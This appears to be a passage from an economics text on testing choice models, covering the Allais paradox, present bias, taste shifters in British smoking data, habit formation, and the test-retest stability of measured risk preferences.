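| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | Nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
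| C | $1 million | $1 million | Nothing |
| D | Nothing | $5 million | Nothing |

A common pattern is to choose A over B and D over C. Write *u*₀, *u*₁ and *u*₅ for the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million. Choosing A requires

*u*₁ > 0.01*u*₀ + 0.10*u*₅ + 0.89*u*₁, or 0.11*u*₁ > 0.01*u*₀ + 0.10*u*₅.

Choosing D requires

0.90*u*₀ + 0.10*u*₅ > 0.11*u*₁ + 0.89*u*₀, or 0.01*u*₀ + 0.10*u*₅ > 0.11*u*₁.

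No utilities for the three prizes can satisfy both conditions. If winning nothing has utility 0 and winning $1 million has utility 1, the first choice implies that winning $5 million has utility below 1.1, and the second implies that it has utility above 1.1. The choices violate independence because tickets 12–100 pay the same under both options in each pair, yet changing that shared prize from $1 million to nothing reverses the preference.

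One defence of expected utility is that the table describes the outcomes incompletely. Drawing ticket 1 after turning down a certain million may feel much worse than drawing it when the odds were poor anyway, so "nothing" under B and "nothing" under D would be different outcomes with different utilities. This may well be true of some people, but if the analyst can redescribe outcomes whenever a choice doesn't fit, independence no longer rules out any pattern of choices.

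Another response is to drop the assumption that value is linear in probability. Suppose the last percentage point, from 99% to certainty, counts as much as 5 ordinary points, while probabilities up to 11% count at face value. Choosing A then implies only that $5 million is worth less than 1.5 times as much as $1 million, and choosing D still implies that it is worth more than 1.1 times as much. The two choices are now consistent, but the analyst has to estimate the weights as well as the utilities.

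Random noise alone is not a good explanation. Under expected utility, A's advantage over B equals C's advantage over D, so a logit model with the same amount of noise in both choices predicts that the same share of people will choose A as choose C. Errors can make individuals switch, but they should switch equally often in each direction.

Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, reanalysed data from 81 experiments in 29 studies and concluded that the paradox is fragile. It tends to appear when the prizes are large and hypothetical, when the middle prize is close to the top one, and when researchers present each lottery as a simple list of probabilities instead of in stages. In some other designs it tends to reverse, with more people switching from B to C than from A to D. A typical classroom demonstration uses imaginary prizes of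 millions, which makes the paradox more likely to appear.

A related pattern, the *common-ratio effect*, can appear when the chances of winning are scaled down by the same factor. Many people prefer $3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. The second pair divides both probabilities by four, which under expected utility should not change which option a person prefers. Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann (2022), in *How common is the common-ratio effect?*, examined 14,909 observations from 39 articles and found that this effect also depends on the design. It is more likely when the probabilities shrink a lot and when the middle prize is close to the top one.

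Expected utility can therefore be a useful approximation, but it isn't safe to assume. An analyst who estimates utilities from one kind of gamble should be wary of using them to predict choices among gambles with very different probabilities, especially if one option is certain.

### Discounted utility and the shape of *u*

Discounted utility requires separability across time, so the value of this month's spending can't depend on last month's. Someone who gets used to good restaurants violates this assumption. The model also requires the same *u* in every period and *constant discounting*, in which each further period of delay multiplies utility by the same factor. If someone prefers $110 in 13 months to $100 in 12, constant discounting implies that they prefer $110 in a month to $100 today.

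The discount factor is often less intuitive than the *discount rate*, 1/*δ* − 1, which works like an interest rate on utility. Suppose Finn is indifferent between $100 now and $121 in a year. If his utility is linear in money, then 100 = 121*δ*, so his discount rate is 21%. If his utility is the square root of money, then 10 = 11*δ*, so his discount rate is 10%. His indifference is consistent with either rate because, when returns diminish, 21% more money gives him only 10% more utility, so it takes more money to make up for the same impatience.

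To tell these apart, the analyst needs separate evidence about the shape of *u*. In *Eliciting Risk and Time Preferences*, Andersen, Harrison and colleagues (2008) got this evidence by asking a sample of Danish adults to choose between safer and riskier lotteries. The same adults also chose between a smaller payment sooner and a larger one later. The researchers then estimated one utility function and one discount rate from both sets of choices together. The estimated discount rate was about 25% a year when they assumed linear utility, but about 10% when they allowed for the curvature revealed by the lottery choices.

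This large correction depends on two further assumptions. The first is that *u* is the same for risk and for time. If some people avoid gambles because they value certainty for its own sake, as the Allais choices suggest, their *u* is less curved than their lottery choices imply, and the corrected rate is too low.

The analyst also has to decide what Finn adds the payment to. The 10% figure assumes the payment is all the money he has. If he already has $10,000 to spend in each period, an extra $100 raises the square root by 0.499 and an extra $121 raises it by 0.603. His discount rate is then 20.9%, almost exactly what linear utility gives. The correction is therefore large only if people think about experimental payments more or less in isolation, or compare them with something small like a day's spending.

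### Present bias

Suppose Gita would take $100 today over $110 in a month, but would wait for $110 in 13 months over $100 in 12. Constant discounting rules this out. The usual alternative, *quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, multiplies the utility of everything after the present by an extra factor *β*:

U = *u*(*x*₀) + *β*[*δu*(*x*₁) + *δ*²*u*(*x*₂) + …].

If *β* is below 1, the person has *present bias*. With linear utility, *β* = 0.8 and *δ* = 1, $110 in a month is worth 88 to Gita, so she takes the $100 today. If both payments are pushed back a year, they are worth 88 and 80 to her now, with the larger payment still worth more, so she plans to wait for it. When the year is up, she will want to change her mind, although *β*, *δ* and *u* have stayed the same.

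Gita's two choices imply different exchange rates between the same two months, so an analyst who sees only the choice she makes on the day will think her much less patient than one who sees only her plan. The formula reconciles the choices but doesn't determine which better reflects what she wants.

It is still unclear how common present bias is. In *Discounting Behavior* (2014), Andersen, Harrison and colleagues re-examined the question with a design that controls for the curvature of *u*. They found no support for quasi-hyperbolic discounting in their sample of Danish adults, and only small departures from constant discounting.

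### Testing the sum over time

Those estimates assume a particular formula for *u*, but *Testable Implications of Models of Intertemporal Choice* (Echenique, Imai and Saito, 2020) develops tests that assume only diminishing or constant returns. For example, if "heads" on Eva's tickets meant money this month and "tails" meant money next month, her two purchases would refute every additive model with diminishing returns, because she moved money towards the first month when its relative price had risen. This holds however much she discounts and even if her utility function differs between months.

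They applied the tests to two earlier experiments. In one, 97 people each made 45 choices about how to divide 100 tokens between a sooner and a later payment. In the other, 1,060 members of an American internet panel each made 12 choices about how to divide $500 between two dates. The table shows the share of participants whose choices each model fits perfectly. Each model allows everything the model in the row above it allows, except that the third row leaves out a few people with a *β* above 1, whom quasi-hyperbolic discounting includes.

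| Model | 97 people, 45 choices | 1,060 people, 12 choices |
|---|---|---|
| Constant discounting | 29.9% | 21.0% |
| Quasi-hyperbolic discounting | 29.9% | 22.2% |
| Any weights that fall with delay | 39.2% | 27.8% |
| Any weights at all | 42.3% | 29.9% |
| A different utility function for each date | 51.6% | 43.3% |

About half the participants in each experiment made choices that can't be explained by adding up value across dates, if each extra unit of a reward adds no more value than the one before. Echenique and colleagues report that nearly all random choosers would fail the tests, so the people who passed were not just lucky. But a single careless answer among 45 can be enough to fail.

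Adding present bias to the model helped surprisingly little. In the larger experiment, quasi-hyperbolic discounting fitted only 12 people whom constant discounting did not, and half of those were biased towards the future. In each experiment, more than 85% of the people who failed the test for constant discounting made some choices that made sense only without discounting and others that made sense only with it. For example, someone might put more money in the later payment when waiting earned no interest, but more in the sooner payment when waiting did earn interest.

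The smaller experiment was poorly suited to detecting present bias. Over 80% of those who passed the test for constant discounting never took any money on the earliest possible date, so *β* had no visible effect on their choices. They took the whole sum later whenever waiting earned them more, as would someone who only wanted the most dollars. Anyone with savings or a credit card can do that and still spend the money whenever they like, so choices about dated payments may reveal little about when people want to consume. In the larger experiment, though, most participants split the money every time, and present bias explained hardly any more of their choices.

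Participants in both experiments also had to stick to their decisions. Shoppers can revise their plans, which makes the model harder to test with ordinary purchases. In *Revisiting the Non-Parametric Analysis of Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2025) examined a 2021 test for shoppers who have present bias and foresee their own changes of mind. They showed that some purchase records pass the test even though no such shopper could have produced them.

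Adding up value across both chances and time can also misrepresent preferences. Suppose one gamble pays $100 in each of two years if a coin lands heads, and nothing in either year if it lands tails. A second gamble pays $100 in only one of the two years, and a coin toss decides which. Both gambles give a 50% chance of $100 in each year, so anyone who maximises a discounted sum of expected utilities must be indifferent between them. Someone who prefers the second gamble is *correlation averse*, meaning that they dislike having all their good years together and all their bad years together. In separate experiments, Andersen, Harrison and colleagues found that participants were correlation averse, and concluded that adding up utility across periods misrepresents their preferences.

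### An argument for adding up an agent's values

So far the sums have been over chances and dates. An agent may also care about several different things, such as free time, money and other people's welfare, and an observer may want to know whether their values add up too.

Suppose Hana spends an extra hour travelling on Monday to save $10, then pays $30 on Saturday to save an hour. If the two hours matter equally to her, she could have reversed both decisions and ended up with the same amount of time and $20 more. However much she values time relative to money, she would do better by trading them at a constant rate.

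*A fungibility theorem*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, generalises this argument, building on a result that Stuart Armstrong had posted earlier. Suppose an agent has values V₁ to Vₙ, each of which gives every available policy a number. A policy is a plan for all the decisions the agent will face. Two premises are needed:

1. For any two policies and any probability *c*, there is a policy whose score on every value is *c* times the first policy's score plus (1 − *c*) times the second's. If each score is an expected value, tossing a suitably weighted coin between the two policies achieves this.
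2. The agent's policy is *Pareto optimal*, which means that no other policy scores at least as high on every value and higher on some.

The agent's policy therefore maximises *c*₁V₁ + … + *c*ₙVₙ for some weights *c*₁ to *c*ₙ, none negative and not all zero.

To see why the first premise matters, suppose three policies score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on two values. Without coin tosses, (4, 4) is Pareto optimal, but no weighted sum selects it, because every weighted sum ranks at least one of the extremes higher. With coin tosses, an even chance of the two extremes scores (5, 5) on average, so (4, 4) is no longer Pareto optimal. In general, the set of achievable scores is convex once the agent can mix policies, so a straight line (or a plane, with three values) can touch it at any Pareto optimal point without cutting through it. The slope of that line gives the weights.

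John Harsanyi had proved a similar theorem about societies in 1955. He assumed that each person's preferences over lotteries fit expected utility, that society's do too, and that society is indifferent whenever everyone in it is. Take two people, and set everyone's utility and society's to 0 for some outcome O. Outcome X gives the first person utility *a* and the second 0, Y gives them 0 and *b*, and Z gives them *a* and *b*. An even chance of X or Y gives the two people expected utilities of *a*/2 and *b*/2, and so does an even chance of Z or O. Both people are indifferent between these lotteries, so society must be too:

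½U(X) + ½U(Y) = ½U(Z) + ½U(O), and therefore U(Z) = U(X) + U(Y).

Mixing each outcome with O shows in the same way that society's utility is proportional to each person's, so society's utility is a weighted sum of theirs. The same proof works if we replace the two people with two values of one agent. The fungibility theorem assumes less, because it doesn't require that the agent already maximises the expectation of a single overall utility function.

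### Objections to the weighted sum

Harsanyi's proof compares the same kind of lotteries as the test for correlation aversion, and the same objection applies. A parent might prefer flipping a coin to decide whether both children get a treat or neither does over flipping it to decide which child gets one. If the parent's only values are the two children's welfare, this preference violates Harsanyi's third assumption. Adding equality between the children as a third value would make the theorem apply again. But this value depends on both children, so an observer could no longer work out what each child's welfare contributes separately.

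A similar problem arises for the coin toss that turned (4, 4) into (5, 5). After the toss, the agent has either 10 of one value and none of the other, or the reverse. This is an improvement under the theorem, which assumes that only the expected score on each value matters. That assumption is reasonable if the scores already account for diminishing returns and risk aversion, which plain amounts such as dollars or hours don't. The result is therefore linear in the agent's values, not in the quantities of things that produce them.

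The theorem also doesn't determine the weights. Every set of positive weights selects a Pareto-optimal policy, so someone who cares almost only about money and someone who cares almost only about free time can both follow Pareto-optimal policies. An observer can infer bounds on the weights from an agent's choices. If the options score (10, 0), (7, 6) and (0, 10) on two values, and the agent chooses (7, 6), a unit of the first value must be worth between 0.57 and 2 units of the second. As with the apples and pears, these bounds assume that the values add up.

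In the comments on the essay, Wei Dai objected that an agent can choose a Pareto-optimal option from every menu without having a fixed set of weights. Suppose an agent always maximises the product of its scores on two values. Offered mixtures of (10, 0) and (0, 10), it picks (5, 5), which fits equal weights. Offered mixtures of (20, 0) and (0, 10), it picks (10, 5), which fits only if the second value has twice the weight of the first.

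The reply is that such an agent does worse overall if it can choose its policy before it knows which menu it will face. If the two menus are equally likely, the product rule scores (7.5, 5) on average. Taking (0, 10) from the first menu and (20, 0) from the second scores (10, 5) on average, which is better on one value and no worse on the other. Fixed weights of 3 and 4 would produce those choices.

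This reply seems right for an agent that plans ahead, but it makes the weights depend on what the agent expects. If the agent thought the first menu far more likely, taking (0, 10) from it would no longer improve on the product rule, because the average score on the first value would fall. The essay acknowledges that which weighted sums improve on an agent's current policy depends on its beliefs, and that it is unclear whether to use its current or its initial beliefs. An agent that has already learned it is facing the first menu also has less reason to give up (5, 5) for (0, 10), because the gain that would have made up for the loss is in a menu it will never see.

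The theorem is therefore a much better argument for adopting a weighted sum than for assuming that someone already has one. Hana's two decisions about time and money are plausible, and an observer who fitted a single exchange rate to them would get a figure between $10 and $30 an hour that matches neither decision.

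## What happens when tastes change between choices

A change of taste between May and June would explain why Ana's purchases violate GARP, but an analyst who lets tastes change freely learns nothing from comparing the two baskets. Economists who allow for change therefore usually let only one part of a person's preferences vary, or require the change to follow from something they can observe.

### A taste shifter on one good

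Adams, Blundell and colleagues (2015), in *Prices versus preferences*, split utility into a part that stays fixed and a part that varies. For *A* apples and *P* pears on occasion *t*, their model is

Uₜ = *v*(*A*, *P*) + *α*ₜ*A*.

The function *v* is *base utility*, which is the same on every occasion. The *taste shifter* *α*ₜ adds the same amount of utility to every apple bought on occasion *t*. We can set it to 0 in May, so that its value in June measures how much Ana's taste for apples changed.

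A change in taste has the same effect on her choices as a change in price. If each apple now gives her an extra *α* of utility, and one more unit of money gives her *λ*, she chooses as if every apple were discounted by *α*/*λ*. Her *effective price* for an apple is the shop price minus this discount. If she comes to like apples less, *α* is negative and the effective price is higher than the shop price.

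In June an apple cost 2 and a pear cost 1. Ana bought 2 apples and 1 pear, though she could have afforded the basket she bought in May, 1 apple and 2 pears. Let *π* be the effective price of an apple in June, meaning its market price minus any extra value it had for her that month, relative to base utility. At that price, June's basket costs 2*π* + 1 and May's costs *π* + 2. If *π* is less than 1, May's basket costs more than June's, and her two choices no longer conflict. Since the market price was 2, the extra value of an apple must have been more than 1 unit of money to remove the conflict.

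For example, suppose Ana's utility was *A* + 2*P* in May and 4*A* + 2*P* in June, so the shifter rose from 0 to 3. Whichever fruit she chose, each unit of money bought 1 unit of utility at May's prices and 2 at June's. Both baskets used up her budget, so each was among the best she could afford. The discount in June was 3/2 = 1.50, and the effective price of an apple was 0.50.

Ana might instead have lost interest in pears. Her choices also fit a model in which the effective price of a pear in June was more than 2 instead of 1. The two purchases don't show which taste changed.

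### Why one shifter can explain almost anything

Adams and colleagues prove that if the quantity of one good is different on every occasion, letting the taste for that good alone vary can rationalise any record of purchases, however many other goods the record contains.

To see why, suppose we raise the effective price of apples on every occasion until apples dominate the cost of every basket. Any basket with more apples than the one Ana bought would then have been too expensive, and any basket with fewer would have been cheaper. Each of her purchases is therefore revealed preferred only to baskets with fewer apples, so a chain of comparisons can never return to its starting point and form a cycle. Hal Varian showed in 1988 that utility maximisation has almost no testable consequences if the analyst can't see the price of one good. The argument here extends his theorem to changing tastes,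 since a good with an unknown taste shifter in effect has an unknown price.

The three baskets in the cycle of the shopper who also bought plums contained 2, 0 and 1 apples. These quantities all differ, so the theorem applies. Changing the effective price of an apple in one month is enough to remove the cycle. If the July price was less than 1.50 instead of 2, July's basket is no longer revealed preferred to August's.

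A model this flexible can't predict much either. It will fit whatever Ana buys next, as long as the number of apples is new. It can fail only when quantities repeat. If both of Ana's baskets had also contained one plum, a new taste for plums would have added the same utility to each and couldn't have explained why she switched. Similarly, if a household buys no tobacco in two years, a change in its taste for tobacco can't explain a contradiction between its other purchases in those years.

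An analyst can make the model testable by limiting how far tastes may move. Suppose Ana's tastes are fixed, except that the value of an apple to her in June can differ from base utility by at most 0.50. Her purchases then refute the model, because explaining them requires a difference of more than 1. The analyst has to get the limit from something other than her purchases, such as evidence on how much people's preferences vary when researchers measure them twice.

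### Finding the smallest change

Adams and colleagues look for the smallest change in tastes that would make a record of choices consistent, rather than imposing a limit. They choose the utility numbers, the marginal utilities of money and the shifters to minimize the sum of the squared shifters while satisfying Afriat's inequalities with the shifters added. They fix the first shifter at 0 and the first marginal utility of money at some positive number, since otherwise the units would be arbitrary.

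Which change in tastes counts as "smallest" depends on whether it is measured in utility or in willingness to pay. If the marginal utility of money in May is 1, the smallest shifter that reconciles Ana's purchases is 2. Money is then worth the same to her in both months, so the discount is also 2 and June's apples are effectively free. In the earlier example, the shifter was 3 but the discount was only 1.50, because money was worth twice as much to her in June. The solution with the smaller change in utility has the larger change in willingness to pay. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that the size of a shifter has no clear behavioural meaning and express their results as changes in willingness to pay, but their method still chooses among solutions by the size of the shifters.

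### Smoking in Britain, 1980–2000

Tobacco is a good case for this method because its price and people's knowledge of its dangers rose at the same time. Adams and colleagues asked whether higher prices alone could explain why people in Britain smoked less. They used every second year of the Family Expenditure Survey from 1980 to 2000 and followed people who were 25 to 35 in 1980. Few smokers start after 25, so the group of potential smokers was fairly stable. They divided people into those who had left school by 15, the legal minimum at the time, and those who had stayed longer.

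The survey interviewed different households each year, so Adams and colleagues couldn't follow individual smokers. Instead, they ranked the households in each education group by the share of their spending that went on tobacco, and followed positions in that ranking. A "light" smoker spent a larger share than 55% of their group, a "moderate" smoker more than 65%, and a "heavy" smoker more than 75%. They had to assume that changes in prices and tastes never reordered people within a group, an assumption they call "strong but not incredible".

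Rising incomes posed another problem, because budgets that keep growing may never cross. The researchers therefore estimated what each group would have bought with a budget set by its earlier choices. In each period, the typical smoker at a given position could just afford the basket estimated for two years before. The table shows the estimated share of this budget spent on tobacco.

| Smoker | Left school by 15: 1980 | Left school by 15: 2000 | Stayed longer: 1980 | Stayed longer: 2000 |
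|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 6.7% | 3.0% | 1.3% | 0% |
| Moderate | 8.3% | 6.7% | 3.6% | 0.6% |
| Heavy | 10.7% | 9.4% | 7.1% | 2.5% |

Price rises alone could not explain the fall in any of the six groups. Explaining it required a larger shift in tastes away from tobacco for the more educated groups, and the difference was statistically significant for light and moderate smokers but not for heavy ones. In several years, the tastes of heavy smokers who had left school early did not differ significantly from their 1980 tastes.

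Smokers often drink too, so the researchers repeated the analysis separately for light and heavy drinkers. The less educated groups again usually changed less, but the gap between education groups was significant only among moderate smokers who drank little. People who both smoked and drank heavily hardly changed, whatever their education.

These results support the view that something besides price reduced smoking, but they are less informative about what it was. Health information is one candidate. The share of people who believed that smoking causes heart disease rose from 45% in 1984 to 83% in 1996 among the more educated, and from 40% to 72% among the less educated. This rise fits the pattern in the estimates, but Adams and colleagues did not test the link. The shifter captures anything that changed the appeal of a cigarette, including social disapproval and restrictions on where people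 could smoke.

The estimates also combine differences between people with changes over time. All six groups share one base utility function, and the benchmark is heavy smokers with less education in 1980. A light smoker's shifter therefore partly reflects that light smokers never liked tobacco as much as heavy smokers did. Comparing two years for the same group gives better evidence of change than the level in any one year.

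### Stigler and Becker's case for fixed tastes

Someone who quits smoking after learning that cigarettes cause heart disease may have wanted to stay healthy all along. On this view, their tastes stayed the same while they learned more about the risks of smoking. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, George Stigler and Gary Becker (1977) proposed that economists look for explanations like this wherever tastes seem to change. They suggested treating tastes as stable over time and similar between people, and looking for differences in prices and incomes instead.

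Their approach distinguishes what people buy from what they ultimately want. A household uses goods, time and skill to produce things such as health or the enjoyment of music, and its stable preferences are for what it produces. Each of these things has an effective price, which depends on the amount of goods and time needed to produce it.

Alfred Marshall observed that the more good music someone hears, the more they are likely to want. Stigler and Becker explain this by arguing that listening builds skill, which they call *consumption capital*. Suppose a novice needs two hours to get as much from music as an experienced listener gets in one, and both value an hour at $12. The same enjoyment costs the novice $24 in time and the experienced listener $12. The experienced listener may consume more of it because it is cheaper, even if their tastes haven't changed.

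Heroin works the opposite way. Past use lowers the euphoria that each dose produces, so euphoria becomes more expensive. Suppose a user first gets 10 units of euphoria from 10 doses, but later gets only half a unit per dose. If they cut back to 8 units, they need 16 doses, so they use more heroin for less euphoria. Stigler and Becker conclude that use grows this way only if demand for euphoria responds weakly to its price. They infer that taxes and arrests would do little to reduce an addict's use, whereas a tax on something like music would have a larger effect on people who had grown to love it.

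They treat advertising the same way. A successful advertisement makes people believe, rightly or wrongly, that a product gives them more of what they already wanted. A jewellery advert might convince a buyer that one necklace brings as much prestige as two. In effect, the price of prestige has halved, while the buyer's desire for it hasn't changed.

The main argument for this approach is that it requires the analyst to say what changed. Stigler and Becker complain that changes in taste provide "endless degrees of freedom", and decades later Adams and colleagues proved a theorem about taste shifters that confirms this. Explanations based on prices must at least be consistent with what economists know about how people respond to prices.

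But consumption capital is often as hard to observe as taste. If the analyst can assume that a listener's hidden skill rose or fell whenever that would fit the purchases, the explanation is as flexible as one that assumes the listener's tastes changed. Stigler and Becker accept that their thesis can't be proved directly, and want economists to judge it by how useful its explanations are. A particular explanation can be refuted once the analyst specifies what builds the capital up, how quickly it fades and how it affects demand.

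The choice between the two descriptions also affects judgments about welfare. Stigler and Becker argue that someone who uses heroin with an accurate view of the consequences is better off than if they were prevented from using it. This follows if the person's tastes stay the same throughout their life. If heroin changes those tastes, starting may be better by their earlier tastes but worse by their later ones, and the choice to start reveals only the earlier tastes.

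### Testing models of habit

Habit models make this idea testable against purchase data. In *Habits Revealed*, Crawford (2009) derived a test for the standard version, in which people know how today's consumption will affect them later and plan accordingly. In the simplest case, a smoker has a fixed utility function that depends on what they consume in the current quarter and how much they smoked in the previous one.

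Suppose a pack of cigarettes costs 3, and smoking it makes the next quarter worse by an amount worth 1 today. A smoker who plans ahead will buy packs until the last one is worth 4 at the time of smoking, because 4 − 1 = 3. The analyst can't observe the 4 or the 1, but their difference must equal the price. They must also fit a single utility function across all quarters, with a constant marginal utility of money over the person's life. This gives a version of cyclical monotonicity, the condition for quasilinear utility, in which last quarter's smoking counts as an extra good. For each discount factor from 0.95 to 1 a quarter, in steps of 0.005, the analyst uses a linear program to check whether such values exist.

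Crawford applied the test to 2,388 Spanish households that bought tobacco. The survey ran from 1985 to 1997 and followed each household for up to eight quarters, with spending divided into 14 groups of goods. He tested each household separately, so tastes could differ between households in any way. He also estimated how often random choices would pass the test. The *life-cycle model* in the table assumes the same planning over time but no habits.

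| Model | Households that fit | Random choices that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Any stable utility within each quarter (GARP) | 97.2% | 96.1% |
| Life-cycle model | 4.6% | 3.1% |
| Habits in tobacco, lasting one quarter | 24.4% | 24.6% |
| Habits in tobacco, lasting two quarters | 91.3% | 79.8% |
| Habits in all goods, lasting one quarter | 98.5% | 90.9% |

Crawford concludes that adding habits makes the data much easier to reconcile with the theory. The share of households that pass does rise (first column), but the share of random choices that pass rises nearly as fast (second column). With habits lasting one quarter, households pass no more often than random choices do. Selten's score, the gap between the columns, is highest for habits lasting two quarters, at about 0.12, which is some evidence that habits last longer than one quarter.

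Passing the test didn't reveal much about patience either. Each discount factor in the range worked for most households that fitted the one-quarter model, and the share was almost the same for each factor. For the typical household in this group, past smoking mattered about as much as current smoking, but this estimate deserves little weight because random choices would have passed the test just as often.

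Some failures may be due to errors in the data. The survey didn't record the interest rates that households faced, so Crawford used the national average for consumer loans. He calculated how far prices and interest rates would have to move for each failing household to pass. About half of them would pass with an interest rate within roughly half a percentage point of the average. People borrow at different rates, so errors of that size are plausible, but allowing for them would presumably help random choices pass too.

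A habits model becomes more flexible with each past quarter of consumption it includes, and if habits can last as long as the record, no purchases can refute it. *I'll never forget my first cigarette* (2013) models all past smoking as a single stock of addiction that affects current utility, so it doesn't need a separate term for each past quarter. On Spanish cigarette purchases, this model had better predictive success than either the short-lived habits model or the life-cycle model.

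Data can also clearly contradict habit models. Dynan (2000), in *Habit Formation in Consumer Preferences*, tested a simple model that links the strength of habits to how consumption changes over time. She found no evidence of habits in the yearly food spending of American households. Food habits that fade within a few months might not show up in yearly data, so her result counts against long-lasting habits more than against habits in general.

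A habit model can fit someone's choices even when they are influenced by anticipation of future consumption rather than by past consumption. Someone might enjoy a modest dinner less because they ate at a good restaurant last week, or because they are looking forward to eating at one next week. In *Testing for Intertemporal Nonseparability*, Crawford and Polisson (2013) showed that an analyst cannot distinguish a model of habits from a model of anticipation using any finite record of prices, interest rates and purchases without assuming more about the shape of utility.

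### When the product changes instead

Sometimes the good changes while the shopper's tastes stay the same. Ana might have bought more apples in June because they were sweeter than in May. The *repackaging model* treats better quality as more of the original good, so ten trips to a beach after it is cleaned might count as eleven trips before.

Ana's purchases no longer conflict if June's apples were either more than 1.5 times as good as May's or less than two thirds as good. In the first case, her two June apples were worth more than three May apples, so a basket equivalent to June's would have cost more than the 5 she spent in May, at May's prices. In the second case, replacing the one apple she bought in May would have taken more than 1.5 June apples, so a basket equivalent to May's would have cost more than 5 in June.

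Unrestricted changes in quality can explain nearly any record of choices, as taste shifters can. If apples improved fast enough, a shopper who always bought some could not have afforded any later basket at any earlier date, so the shopper's revealed preferences could not form a cycle.

Blow and Blundell (2018) apply these adjustments in *A Nonparametric Revealed Preference Approach to Measuring the Value of Environmental Quality*. People don't buy clean seawater directly, but they pay to travel to the beach. Cleaner water makes a trip more valuable, which has the same effect as a stronger taste for trips. Blow and Blundell propose to estimate the smallest shift in taste that makes people's purchases consistent, convert it into a lower effective price for trips, and calculate bounds on how much the improvement was worth. The method leaves out any value people place on clean water they never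 visit.

Measurements of water quality make this explanation easier to check than a pure change of taste. If the estimated shifts don't follow the measured quality, the analyst has reason to doubt that quality caused them. Without such evidence, the analyst is largely free to choose the explanation. Blow and Blundell warn that some set of adjustments will always remove a violation, and show that the CCEI does so by loosening the same inequalities that a taste shifter loosens. So Ana may have wasted up to 20% of her money, come to like apples more, or bought apples of a different quality.

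### Do people keep their preferences when they form a couple?

Stability also matters when economists combine choices made by people in different circumstances. Surveys usually record what a couple buys but not which partner consumes it. To work out how couples share resources, economists often assume that people in couples have the same preferences as single people, whose purchases are easier to interpret.

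Hubner (2026), in *It's complicated*, tested this assumption without observing anyone marry or divorce. If it holds, a couple's purchases should still make sense as the joint decision of two single people with the same preferences as the partners. Hubner didn't know which single person matched which partner, so he tested whether any set of matches could produce the purchases of couples, single men and single women all at once. This requires enough single people with each type of preference to match the partners in couples.

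He sorts single people into types using the comparisons he draws from their purchases with GARP. For couples, he uses a version of the axiom that allows two people with different preferences to decide together, so a couple can appear inconsistent as a unit without counting as irrational. Tastes can differ among men and among women, but the test assumes that people care about a potential partner's characteristics and not about who the partner is.

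Hubner compared the mix of preferences among single people with the mix among partners, and rejected stable preferences in household surveys from the Netherlands, Russia and Spain. The result makes it risky to use single people's choices to infer how much each partner gains from a couple's spending. It is weaker evidence that moving in together changes what people want, because people with certain tastes may be more likely to find a partner, and the mixes could then differ even if nobody's preferences changed. Records of the same people before and after they form a couple would be a more direct test, if they also showed what each partner consumed.

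## How stable measured preferences are

An analyst who wants to limit how much tastes can change in a model needs evidence of how much they do change, and the most direct way to get it is to measure the same people twice. But two measurements can differ even when tastes haven't changed. Suppose Iris says in March that a ticket with an even chance of $40 or nothing is worth $18 to her, and in September says it is worth $14. She may have become more cautious, perhaps because she lost her job. She may have no exact figure in mind and might say anything from $13 to $19 on a given day. Or the researcher may have asked for her selling price in March and her buying price in September.

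If her tastes changed, each answer was right when she gave it, and their average would not describe her at either date. If the difference is random error, the average of $16 is probably a better estimate than either answer. If the difference comes from the wording, asking the same question many times would give a precise figure that still might not predict what she does when someone presents the choice differently.

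### What error does to a correlation

Researchers usually measure stability with the *test-retest correlation*, the correlation across people between their scores on two occasions. It is 1 if the scores line up perfectly and 0 if the earlier scores don't help to predict the later ones. It isn't affected when everyone's score changes by the same amount. If every participant valued the ticket at $4 less the second time, the correlation would still be 1.

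Random error lowers the correlation even if preferences are fixed. Suppose the ticket's true value varies between people with a standard deviation of $3, and each answer adds an independent error that also has a standard deviation of $3. The variance of the answers is 9 + 9 = 18. Only the true values carry over from one occasion to the next, so the correlation is 9/18 = 0.5. This ratio is the measure's *reliability*:

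reliability = Var(true values) / [Var(true values) + Var(errors)].

Reliability can be low even when no one answers erratically, because people with similar values are harder to tell apart. If the true values had a standard deviation of $1, the reliability would fall to 1/10, although everyone's answers would be as steady as before.

The time between measurements helps to separate error from real change. Error lowers the correlation as much after a week as after ten years, but real changes build up. The psychologists Ivana Anusic and Ulrich Schimmack proposed a formula for this in 2016. After *t* years, the correlation is

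*r*(*t*) = *R*[1 − *C*(1 − *s*ᵗ)],

where *R* is the reliability, *C* is the share of the true differences that comes from changeable factors, and *s* is how strongly those factors persist from one year to the next. If *R* = 0.6, *C* = 0.5 and *s* = 0.8, the correlation is 0.54 after one year and 0.33 after ten, and it never falls below 0.3. A mood that comes and goes between two surveys counts as error in this model, even if it really did change what the person wanted that day.

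### Choice tasks compared with self-reports

In *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected 358 measures of people's appetite for risk from 33 panels, which survey the same people repeatedly. The panels had 579,114 respondents in total. They fitted the formula separately to three kinds of measure. The last column of the table gives the average correlation between different measures of the same kind.

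| Kind of measure | Example | Reliability (95% interval) | Agreement within the kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated risk taking | How willing are you to take risks? | 0.61 (0.52–0.70) | 0.41 |
| Reported frequency of risky behaviour | How many drinks did you have this week? | 0.60 (0.42–0.78) | 0.21 |
| Choice tasks | Share of risky lotteries chosen | 0.25 (0.17–0.34) | 0.20 |

A reliability of 0.25 means that errors contribute three times as much variance as true differences between people. If someone picks the risky lottery 20 percentage points more often than average, our best guess is that they would be only 5 points above average if they repeated the task soon afterwards. Combining nine such tasks would raise the reliability to 0.75 if their errors were independent and they all measured the same thing.

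It isn't clear that different measures of preference capture the same thing. Across all pairs of measures, the average correlation was only 0.17. Choice tasks had a correlation of 0.15 with self-ratings and 0.02 with reported behaviour. Because of measurement error, two measures of the same trait can't correlate by more than the square root of the product of their reliabilities. For choice tasks and reported behaviour, that ceiling is about 0.39, so error alone can't explain a correlation of 0.02. For two choice tasks, the ceiling is about 0.25, not far above the 0.20 that Bagaïni and colleagues found. By this rough calculation, choice tasks may disagree with each other mainly because they are noisy, but they disagree with reports of everyday behaviour mainly because they measure something else.

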